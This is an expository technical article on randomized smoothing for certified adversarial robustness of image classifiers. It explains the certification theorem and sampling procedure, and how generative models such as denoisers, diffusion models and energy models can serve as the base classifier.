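# Randomized smoothing combined with generative models of noisy images

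## Randomized smoothing and why ordinary classifiers fail under noise

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a provable guarantee against small changes to its input. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. When one label is far more common than the rest, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the original image can alter the result. The method works with any classifier, but the guarantee is useful only if the classifier can recognise noisy images, which ordinary classifiers cannot do. The first widely used remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images. Another leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model, which is a model of how images are distributed, to handle the noise.

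### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The guarantee matters because of adversarial examples. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) give the usual definition in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*. For a classifier f, an image x and a small number ε, an adversarial example is an image x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). In their illustration, an attacker alters a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to see, and the network labels the result a gibbon. The pattern looks like noise, but the attacker computes it from the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

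"Distance" here means the Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, of the change to an image. If δ is the list of changes to the d pixel values, then ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has d = 3,072. An image from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, has about 150,000 values at the usual resolution of 224 by 224. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could move one value across its whole range, a hundred values by a tenth of the range each, or a thousand by about 3% each. A guarantee with radius 1.0 is therefore modest for a large image.

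Researchers proposed many defences against such attacks in the 2010s, but stronger attacks broke most of them. Some researchers therefore turned to certified defences, which come with a proof that the label stays constant in some region around the input. Early proofs traced the effect of a perturbation through the network layer by layer, and they did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for it with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. Both guarantees were loose, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

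### The theorem

The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier f labels one noisy copy of an image. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label f gives most often when the noise is Gaussian:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, on the 0 to 1 scale. Let c_A be the winning label at x, let p_A be the probability that f returns it on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

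R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. If the vote splits 80 to 20, the radius drops to 0.42, and at 60 to 40 it drops to 0.13. The smoothed classifier returns the same label in all three cases, but the guaranteed radius shrinks quickly once the base classifier starts to make mistakes on noisy copies.

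The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and an attacker who changes x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The defender knows only what share of the original cloud f labels c_A, and wants to know how small that share could become after the shift. Proving the formula therefore means finding the worst base classifier, which is the function that assigns c_A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud among all functions that assign c_A to a share p_A of the original cloud.

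The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, answers this. The worst function spends its c_A labels on the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one. For two Gaussians of equal spread the ratio of the densities at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), with a = 1/σ² and b a constant, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The c_A region of the worst function is therefore a half-space. It ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the attacker moves straight towards that boundary. After a move of length ‖δ‖ the share of c_A is

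Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Similarly, the runner-up's share grows the most if its region is the half-space on the far side, where it reaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The label does not change as long as c_A still has the larger share. Solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R. In the example with a vote of 99 to 1, the two half-spaces meet at a boundary 1.16 from x.

Other researchers soon published a second derivation of the formula that is easier to remember. For any label, Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + ε) = label)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves. The winner's value can fall, and the runner-up's can rise, no faster than this, so the gap between them cannot close before x has moved a distance R.

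The half-spaces also show that the bound is tight. For any δ longer than R, they form a valid base classifier that has exactly the vote shares p_A and p_B but whose smoothed version no longer returns c_A, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two shares alone. The certified radius is still only a lower bound on robustness, and the smoothed version of a particular network may well withstand larger changes, because the network's regions are not half-spaces. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns one label on a short interval around zero and another label everywhere else. With a suitable interval, the smoothed classifier returns the second label at every point, so no change can fool it, yet the certified radius at zero can be arbitrarily small.

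### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Select a label. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Count votes. Draw a new and much larger batch, 100,000 copies, and count how many of them the base classifier gives the candidate label.
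3. Bound p_A from below. From the count, compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson confidence bound, which is a number that lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. They set α = 0.001.
4. Certify or abstain. If the bound exceeds ½, return the candidate label with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise return no answer.

The two batches must be separate because the label that won the first count may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes to estimate its share could inflate the bound. The last step doesn't estimate the runner-up's share. It assumes that every vote the winner might have lost went to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A. This assumption makes little difference, since in practice most votes for other labels do go to one rival.

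Because the procedure estimates probabilities by sampling, the radius it returns is valid with probability at least 99.9% over the noise draws. In the running example, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989 on the top class's probability, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.145.

Sampling reduces the certified radius much more when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 votes agree, the best lower bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. No input can have a larger certified radius, even if the base classifier returns the same label everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ. In practice, a large radius therefore requires a large σ, which requires a base classifier that can classify very noisy images.

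Certification is also slow. On one graphics card of the time, it took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Getting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, with 65% of the answers correct and no answer for 12% of the images.

Papers in this field usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires a correct label because a certificate by itself shows only that the label is constant nearby. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns one fixed label for every input, with an expected vote share of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, but the classifier is useless. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the accuracy of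 the smoothed classifier on unaltered images, which makes it a convenient measure of how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody attacks.

### What clean training leaves out

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the base classifier was built or trained, so it holds even for one trained only on clean images, without noise or adversarial examples. The radius it guarantees, however, does depend on these choices.

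Gaussian noise moves almost every image far from its original position. In d dimensions, the noise has a length close to σ√d. At σ = 0.5, that is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 194 for an ImageNet image, while the certified radius can never exceed 1.9. Cohen and colleagues describe natural images and their noisy versions as having virtually disjoint support, meaning that they occupy different parts of the space. A network that has seen only clean images has not been trained to label noisy ones, but the smoothed classifier runs the network only on noisy copies of the input.

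In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied randomized smoothing directly to standard pretrained networks and compared them with networks of the same architecture trained on noisy images. At radius 0.5, the standard ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4%, compared with 52% for the noise-trained one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% and 45%. At radius 1.0, the standard classifiers had a certified accuracy of 0% on both datasets.

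In their results, the smoothed classifier behind the 4% on ImageNet labelled only 12% of unattacked images correctly, and the one behind the 3% on CIFAR-10 labelled only 9% correctly, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. The vote usually picks the wrong class even without an attack, so a sharper theorem or a larger sample would not fix the problem.

An undefended classifier copes with faint noise, but the ceiling of 3.8σ then keeps every radius small. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) looked for a noise level that gave both accuracy and useful protection on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. They raised the noise level gradually and attacked the smoothed classifiers with a method designed for them. Without noise in training, accuracy on clean images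 fell just as smoothing began to give useful protection. Networks trained on noise stayed accurate up to higher noise levels. These results measure robustness against actual attacks, not certified robustness, but they agree with the certified figures.

### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues adopted a remedy from Lecuyer and colleagues. They trained the network on images with added Gaussian noise of level σ, keeping the original labels, and then smoothed it with the same σ.

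A short argument supports training on noisy images. Ideally, training would maximise the sum over the training images of log P(f(x + ε) = c), where c is the correct label, because this probability equals p_A when the smoothed classifier labels the image correctly. The hard choice of a single label has no useful gradient, so the argument replaces it with the network's softmax probability for the correct class. The objective for each image is then the logarithm of that probability's average over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the average of the logarithm, which is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Ordinary training on noisy images therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better objective existed.

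The table gives their certified accuracies in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a 110-layer residual network tested on the full test set. The ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, tested on only 500 images, so a difference of two or three points there means little.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
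| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which limits the certified radius at σ = 0.25 to 0.95 for any network. With σ = 1.00, the ImageNet classifier still had a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. No other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet at that point. On CIFAR-10, the large smoothed network beat the strongest competing method at every radius.

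Certified accuracy at equal radius is higher on ImageNet, despite its having a hundred times as many classes, at least partly because its images have higher resolution. Suppose a base classifier handles small images at noise level σ. If the images are instead twice as wide and twice as high, a new classifier can average each block of four pixels and then apply the base classifier. Averaging halves the noise, so the new classifier tolerates 2σ with the same votes as before, and its certified radius doubles. The same radius is therefore not equally hard to reach on the two datasets, and comparisons between methods make sense only within one dataset.

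Achieving these radii reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 83% at the lowest noise level to 47% at the highest, and on ImageNet from 67% to 44%. Some of the loss occurs because heavy noise hides what is in a picture. Gao and colleagues propose a further reason, based on an idealised model of training with noise in which each training image influences the label of every other, with a weight that depends on the distance between them and on σ. Above a threshold noise level, the model cannot fit some assignments of labels, because the combined influence of surrounding images from another class outweighs an image's own label. They tested the idea on MNIST digits with random labels. A network trained without noise fitted the labels perfectly, and the fit got steadily worse as the noise rose. Because the model is idealised, it offers one plausible cause of the loss but no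 estimate of its size.

Training on noisy images also has a practical drawback, because each noise level needs its own classifier. When Cohen and colleagues trained at one level and smoothed at another, certified accuracy fell, and it fell more when the training noise was too weak than when it was too strong. Training one ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, took them about three days on four graphics cards, so three noise levels required three such runs. Today's largest classifiers take far more computation to train. Retraining is often not an option. Salman and colleagues note that customers of commercial image-recognition services can send in pictures and receive labels but have no access to the network, and that the providers may not want to maintain a robust copy of every model alongside the normal one.

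The theorem requires only a base classifier that labels noisy images well, and that classifier may consist of several parts. An undefended classifier already recognises the objects but cannot deal with Gaussian noise. A separate model can learn to handle the noise from unlabelled images. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier, a method they called denoised smoothing. The question is whether a generative model of noisy images can handle the noise well enough to make retraining the classifier unnecessary.

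## What a model of noisy images can compute

In randomized smoothing, the base classifier's input is a natural image x plus Gaussian noise, y = x + ε. How accurately a classifier can label these noisy images depends on their distribution, which a generative model can learn from unlabelled images. The model can then give an estimate of the clean image, a set of possible clean images, or a probability for each class. These outputs lead to different labels for the same noisy image, and so to different certificates.

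### The distribution of noisy images

If natural images have density p(x), their noisy copies have density

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx

where N(y; x, σ²I) is the density at y of a Gaussian centred on x. Every natural image becomes a round cloud, and p_σ adds up the clouds, weighting each by the probability of its image. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution of p with a Gaussian. The result, p_σ, is the noisy-image distribution.

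The noisy density is easier to learn than p itself. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of pixel values, since almost any random choice of 3,072 values looks like static. Away from that thin part, log p may have no usable gradient, and the training images provide little information about p. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, noise helps in two ways. It makes the density positive everywhere, so the logarithm has a gradient everywhere, and it spreads training examples into the sparse regions between groups of images. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) also describes the smoothed density as an easier target than the clean one.

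Noise also removes detail. At small σ, p_σ keeps nearly all the structure of p. At large σ, the clouds merge, and little remains except the rough location of the images as a group.

### The posterior mean and the score

Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image y. Bayes' theorem gives their probabilities, known as the posterior distribution:

p(x | y) = p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) / p_σ(y)

The average of all these clean images, weighted by their probabilities, is the posterior mean x̂(y). Computing it from the definition would require p, which nobody knows. There is a shortcut that uses only the noisy density:

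x̂(y) = y + σ²∇log p_σ(y)

The gradient ∇log p_σ(y), called the score, points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. Adding σ² times the score to the noisy image y gives the posterior mean.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Differentiate one cloud. The gradient of N(y; x, σ²I) with respect to y is the same Gaussian multiplied by (x − y)/σ².
2. Differentiate the sum. Taking the gradient inside the integral gives ∇p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) (x − y)/σ² dx.
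3. Divide both sides by p_σ(y). The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(y). On the right, p(x) N(y; x, σ²I)/p_σ(y) is the posterior, so the integral is the posterior average of (x − y)/σ², which equals (x̂(y) − y)/σ².

Rearranging gives the formula. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) applies the same steps to other kinds of additive noise. The score is then the posterior average of the gradient of the log noise density. For Gaussian noise, that gradient is linear in x, so the posterior mean appears in the formula. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces the formula to work by Robbins in 1956, a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, after whom it is usually named, and an independent publication by Miyasawa in 1961.

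Saremi and Srivastava consider a simple case in which natural images follow a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation σ₀. The formula then gives x̂(y) = βy, with β = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²). For σ₀ = 1 and σ = 0.5, β is 0.8. Applied to the noisy copies of one image x, the estimate is βx + βε. This shrinks the noise by a fifth, but it also moves the centre of the cloud from x towards the origin. If the images instead form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, the estimate moves towards the nearer cluster when the noise is moderate. As σ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the midpoint between the clusters, where there may be no images.

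### How a network learns the posterior mean

Nobody needs to write down p_σ to use the formula. It is enough to train a network D to remove noise, by taking a clean image x, adding noise, and penalising the squared distance between the network's output and x. For any network D, the average penalty splits into two parts:

E‖D(y) − x‖² = E‖D(y) − x̂(y)‖² + E‖x̂(y) − x‖²

The cross term is zero because, for each y, the differences x − x̂(y) average to zero over the posterior. The last term does not depend on the network, so the penalty is smallest when D(y) = x̂(y). A denoiser trained with squared error therefore approximates the posterior mean, and (D(y) − y)/σ² approximates the score.

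*The Principles of Diffusion Models* credits the same idea, stated for the score, to Vincent in 2011. The true score is unknown, but for a training pair (x, y) the score of the single cloud around x is (x − y)/σ². Vincent showed that a network fitted to these known scores has the same optimum as one fitted to the true score. If the learned score is off by e at some y, the denoised image is off by σ²e, so the extra squared error is σ⁴‖e‖². *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) derives this correspondence between score error and denoising error for general estimation problems with Gaussian noise. The correspondence concerns averages, and a network with a small average error may still denoise some images badly.

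A diffusion model extends such a denoiser to many noise levels. It is one network D(y, σ) that receives the noise level along with the noisy image. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write its training loss for an image x as

Σ_t w_t E‖D(x + σ_t ε, σ_t) − x‖²

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, the noise levels σ_t rise from near zero to a value that hides the image completely, and the weights w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³ are larger at lower noise levels. Up to a constant, the negative of this sum is a lower bound on log p(x) under the model. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of the training images, and the denoising error on a new image gives a rough measure of how probable that image is.

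Diffusion models are best known for producing new pictures. Generation starts from pure noise and moves down through the levels. At each step, the program computes a weighted average of the current image and the network's estimate of the clean one,

[(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) D(x_t, σ_t) + σ_{t−1}² x_t] / σ_t²

and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. When two levels are close, most of the weight stays on the current image, so the picture emerges gradually. The same procedure can also start from a given noisy image y, at the level that matches its noise. With an exact model and small enough steps, it then ends at a posterior sample, a clean image drawn at random from those that could lie behind y. One evaluation of the network gives the posterior mean, whereas a posterior sample usually takes many.

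### Three ways to label a noisy image

Suppose a classifier L labels clean images. A generative model of noisy images offers three ways to label y.

- Denoise and classify: compute the posterior mean and return L(x̂(y)).
- Sample and vote: draw several posterior samples, apply L to each, and return the most common label.
- Compare classes: learn a separate noisy density p_σ(y | c) for each class c, and return the class with the largest p_σ(y | c)P(c), where P(c) is the share of images in class c. Chen and colleagues take all these shares to be equal. This method needs no separate classifier.

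Each of the three can serve as the base classifier in randomized smoothing. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier to be random, so it also covers labels that depend on random posterior samples. Sample and vote then involves two nested votes. The inner vote, over possible clean images behind one noisy copy, gives that copy a label, and the outer vote, over many noisy copies, determines the certificate.

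The standard of comparison is the Bayes classifier for noisy images, which returns the class c with the largest probability P(c | y) for a noisy image y. A rule that answers c for y is right with probability P(c | y), so no rule has higher average accuracy on noisy images than this classifier.

With exact densities, comparing classes gives the Bayes classifier, because P(c | y) = p_σ(y | c)P(c)/p_σ(y) and the denominator is the same for every class. The sample-and-vote method approaches the Bayes classifier if L labels every clean image correctly. The probability that a posterior sample receives label c is then P(c | y), the total posterior probability of the clean images in class c, so with enough samples the most common label is the most probable class.

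Denoise and classify has no such guarantee, even with an exact model and a perfect labeller. It averages the images before labelling, and the average of several images from one class may look like a member of another class.

### An example with three points

In this example, each image is a single number. Class A contains the points −1 and +1, each with probability 0.45, and class B contains only the point 0, with probability 0.1. The noise level is σ = 1, and the noisy observation is y = 0.

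The Gaussian density at distance 1 is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 times its value at distance 0. Class A therefore has weight 0.9 × 0.607 ≈ 0.546, against 0.1 for class B, so the probability of A is 0.546/0.646 ≈ 0.845. The posterior mean is 0 by symmetry. A perfect labeller labels 0 as class B, so denoise and classify returns B, which is wrong 84.5% of the time.

One posterior sample does better. The sample and the true image each come from A with probability 0.845, independently, so their labels agree with probability 0.845² + 0.155² ≈ 0.74. A vote over many samples almost always returns A, which is right 84.5% of the time.

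The difference also appears at values of y other than 0. The table extends the calculation to all noisy observations, assuming the labeller gives any other number the label of the nearest clean point. The last column shows the certified radius at −1 and +1 if one could count infinitely many noisy copies.

| Base classifier | Correct at y = 0 | Correct over all y | Certified radius at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
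| Denoise and classify | 15.5% | 66% | 0.48 |
| One posterior sample | 74% | 82% | 1.29 |
| Vote over many samples, or compare classes | 84.5% | 90% | unlimited |

After smoothing, all three classifiers return A at each of the three clean points, so all have 90% accuracy when nobody attacks. They differ only in the size of A's majority, and hence in the radius. At radius 0.5, denoise and classify has a certified accuracy of zero, while the Bayes classifier still has 90%.

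The example is deliberately unfavourable to the posterior mean, because the rare class lies exactly in the middle of the common one and the noise is as large as the gaps between the points. At σ = 0.3, an observation of 0 comes from class B with probability 0.97, and all three methods agree. The problem depends on how widely the possible clean images differ, which can also be computed from the model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives the posterior covariance as σ²I + σ⁴∇²log p_σ(y), where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. In the example with σ = 1, the posterior standard deviation at y = 0 is 0.92, almost the distance between neighbouring points. For real images, the importance of the problem depends on how often noise leaves several classes plausible, which a three-point example cannot show.

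### Limits that no model removes

Even a perfect model cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. Processing y, for instance by denoising it, and then labelling the result is itself a rule for labelling y, so it cannot have a lower error rate than the Bayes classifier for y. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) states as a theorem that processing the input first never lowers the error rate of the best possible classifier. The error rate stays the same if the processing discards only information that is irrelevant to the class.

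This limit applies to the best possible classifier, so it is compatible with the common practice of cleaning up images before classifying them. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves the limit for two classes and takes its contrast with that practice as a starting point. An undefended classifier is far from optimal on noisy images, so a denoiser can help it a great deal by turning the noisy image into something it can use. A generative model also contributes what it learned about images in general during training, but it adds no further evidence about which image lay behind y.

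In the three-point example, the Bayes classifier is right 90% of the time, but it answers A for every y, so its answer doesn't depend on the observation.

The Bayes classifier is also not always the best base classifier for randomized smoothing. It maximises the share of noisy copies labelled correctly, averaged over all images. Certified accuracy at radius r counts the images for which this share exceeds Φ(r/σ). This threshold follows the usual procedure of assigning all other votes to a single rival class. Another classifier can therefore achieve higher certified accuracy by labelling more noisy copies correctly for images slightly below the threshold, even if it labels fewer correctly for images well above it.

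This is possible with the three points. Suppose a base classifier returns B when y lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and A otherwise. It labels only 61% of noisy observations correctly, against 90% for the Bayes classifier. But it assigns B to 58% of the noisy copies of 0, and A to 62% of the noisy copies of −1 and +1. The smoothed classifier is therefore right at all three points, with a certified radius of 0.19 at 0 and 0.29 at −1 and +1. At radius 0.1, its certified accuracy is 100%, compared with 90% for the smoothed Bayes classifier, which is always wrong about class B. At radius 0.5, the figures are 0% and 90%. An exact model of noisy images gives the highest average accuracy under noise, but the best rule for certified accuracy depends on the radius.

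### Does image size work against smoothing?

The typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with the number of pixel values d, while sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ at any image size. The noise is about 15 times as long as the largest possible certified radius for a 32 by 32 colour image, and about 100 times as long for a 224 by 224 one. Saremi and Srivastava regard this mismatch as a fundamental challenge for randomized smoothing.

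The usual reply is that neighbouring pixels are redundant, so a larger image can tolerate more noise. By the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues, σ, and therefore the certified radius, can be seven times as large at 224 by 224 as at 32 by 32. If the larger image repeats each pixel in a 7 by 7 block, distances between images also grow sevenfold, as does √d.

The total length of the noise is a poor guide to how hard classification is. If the clean image is one of two equally likely candidates a distance D apart, the best rule errs with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)), whatever the number of pixels, because only the part of the noise along the line between the two images can cause an error.

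Saremi and Srivastava doubt that the reply fully answers the problem. Averaging pixels in real photographs also removes detail that a classifier may need. In higher dimensions, noise can move an image away from natural images in more directions, so they expect a denoiser to help more there, though they call the argument far from rigorous.

A simplified case supports their expectation. Suppose all natural images lay in a flat subspace of dimension k, much smaller than d. Noise perpendicular to the subspace would carry no information about the clean image, so only the noise within the subspace, with a typical length of σ√k, would affect the posterior mean. Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, but to the extent that they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, a model of their distribution can discard much of the noise before classification.

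### Smoothing that depends on the data

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, argue more generally for using the data distribution. They consider points in the plane drawn evenly from two discs of radius 1, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with one class per disc. The base classifier returns −1 in the left disc and +1 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the data, but Gaussian noise often moves a point from the left disc into the empty space around it, where the classifier returns +1. They show that for σ of at least 1.48 the smoothed classifier returns +1 everywhere, so it is wrong on half of the data. It already misclassifies even the centre of the left disc once σ exceeds about 0.85, because the probability that a noisy copy of the centre stays inside the disc, 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), then falls below one half.

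The labels in empty space should not count, since no data occur there. Głuch and Urbanke therefore consider weighting each vote by the data density p. With f as the base classifier, the new classifier returns the class c that maximises

∫ over {z : f(z) = c} of N(z; x, σ²I) p(z) dz

Dividing this by p_σ(x) turns the integrand into the posterior p(z | x), so the rule is the same as sample and vote with x treated as a noisy image. It labels both discs correctly at every noise level, because each point of the wrong disc has a mirror image in the correct disc that lies closer to x.

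They also found a case in which the weighted rule fails. One class consists of a small central ball and exponentially many small balls around it. The base classifier is wrong only on the central ball, whose share of the data shrinks exponentially with d. For a point in an outer ball, the central ball is closer than the other outer balls and contains far more data than any one of them, so it dominates the vote. The smoothed classifier mislabels every outer ball, and its error is at least 25%.

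This failure arises because the rule treats clean points as noisy ones. Within randomized smoothing, sample and vote adds the noise first. If x is a random natural image, y its noisy copy and x′ an exact posterior sample given y, then x′ has the same distribution as x. On average, the labeller is therefore wrong on x′ no more often than on natural images, though it may still be wrong often on samples produced from particular images. A real diffusion model also samples from the posterior only approximately.

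Głuch and Urbanke took a different approach that does not use Gaussian noise. Their method divides the space into small cells with randomly placed boundaries and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to data in the same cell as x. If the cells are smaller than the gap between the classes, the method mislabels at most about twice as much of the data as the base classifier does. Most points also lie well away from a boundary, so a small change leaves them in the same cell. To find the majority label, the method needs unlabelled samples from the data distribution, which a generative model could in principle supply.

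Their guarantee requires the gap between the classes to exceed the attacker's change by a factor proportional to d. When the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension d′, the factor grows with d′ instead, so it no longer depends on the number of pixels. The results are theoretical, and they illustrated them with spheres and circles rather than photographs. They also note that the version with the better bounds runs more slowly in high dimensions.

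## Early hybrids that denoise an image before a fixed classifier sees it

Researchers put denoisers in front of image classifiers well before this approach produced useful certificates. Most of these early defences tried to remove the attacker's change, and stronger attacks broke them. Randomized smoothing gives the denoiser the easier task of removing only Gaussian noise, which the defender adds at a known level. The smoothing theorem covers the attacker's change, whatever the denoiser does to it. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising.

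In their work on the first guarantee, Lecuyer and colleagues had already placed a denoising network before a classifier, but they used it largely to speed up training and then retrained the classifier. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 describe attempts to obtain a certificate without changing the classifier.

### A density model and a linear classifier

Saremi and Srivastava began with the density of noisy images. They trained a network φ that takes a noisy image y and returns a single number, its energy. The energy is −log p_σ(y) up to an unknown constant, so probable noisy images have low energy. The constant vanishes in the gradient, and the posterior-mean formula becomes

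x̂(y) = y − σ²∇φ(y)

Their "empirical Bayes smoothed classifier" uses this step as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the input x to get a noisy copy y. The level must match the one used to train φ.
2. Compute the gradient of the energy at y and take the step above.
3. Give the result to a classifier h trained on clean images, and record the label.
4. Vote over many noisy copies and certify as usual.

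Saremi and Srivastava supported the design with a theorem about a linear classifier with two classes, h(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where ⟨w, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the pixel values and b is a constant bias. The boundary between the classes is flat, and the margin, which is the distance from x to the boundary, is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖. Ordinary smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, because more than half of a round cloud of noise centred on x lies on the same side of the boundary as x. With unlimited sampling, the certified radius then equals the margin. They claim that the density model can improve robustness "above the margin".

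Their theorem covers the earlier case of Gaussian images with standard deviation σ₀ around the origin, where the posterior mean is βy and β = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²). They prove that the smoothed classifier then returns h(βx) with radius

R = (1/β) |⟨w, βx⟩ + b| / ‖w‖

They present the factor 1/β, which is larger than 1, as a gain. But the margin in this formula is the margin at βx rather than at x. Multiplying out gives

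R = |⟨w, x⟩ + b/β| / ‖w‖

This is the margin at x of a linear classifier with the same weights and bias b/β instead of b. The result also follows from the definitions, because β is positive and sign(β⟨w, y⟩ + b) therefore equals sign(⟨w, y⟩ + b/β). The denoiser and the classifier together form another linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged. The denoiser shrinks the image by the same factor as the noise, so its only net effect is to move the boundary further from the origin.

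If b = 0, the density model therefore changes nothing. If b is not zero, the class on the origin's side of the boundary gains |b|(1/β − 1)/‖w‖ in radius, and the other class loses the same amount. Images between the old and new boundaries change label. Saremi and Srivastava mention this change of label when they warn that x and βx may lie on different sides of the boundary.

For example, let ‖w‖ = 1, b = 1, σ₀ = 1 and σ = 0.5, so that β = 0.8. The boundary moves from a distance of 1 from the origin to a distance of 1.25. The radius of an image at the origin rises from 1 to 1.25, while the radius of an image that was 1 beyond the old boundary falls to 0.75. If the original classifier labelled every image correctly, about 16% of the images belong to the class beyond the boundary, and the new classifier mislabels a third of them. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 still rises, from 76% to 81%,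 because most images are on the side where the radius grows. However, a classifier that always returned the more common label would have a certified accuracy of 84% at every radius. Changing the bias could produce this kind of gain without a model of noisy images.

The theorem correctly shows that some images end up with a radius larger than their original margin while others end up with a smaller one, but this does not establish that a density model makes a linear classifier more robust overall.

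Denoising does increase the radius in a model with less uniform data. Suppose images have two coordinates, where the first varies and the second is always zero, and the classifier weights them equally, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. The margin is |x₁|/√2, because an attacker can change the second coordinate as well as the first. The posterior mean sets the second coordinate to zero, so the combined classifier ignores it and the radius becomes |x₁|, which is 41% larger for both classes.

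Data in clusters can help in another way. Saremi and Srivastava derived the posterior mean for two Gaussian clusters but could not extend their theorem to this case. In one dimension, the boundary is easy to compute numerically. Suppose the clusters are centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5, the noise level is 0.5, and the classifier's boundary is badly placed at 1. The denoiser pulls noisy values towards the nearer cluster so strongly that the combined classifier's boundary is at about 0.31. The radius at the left-hand centre shrinks from 3 to 2.31, but the smaller radius, at the right-hand centre, grows from 1 to 1.69, which is what a defender wants.

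### Results on handwritten digits

Saremi and Srivastava tested the design on MNIST with a one-layer linear network that labels 92% of clean test digits correctly. They learned the energy separately, used noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6, and certified with 100,000 noisy copies per image. With the better noise level chosen at each radius, the density model raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 30% to 77%.

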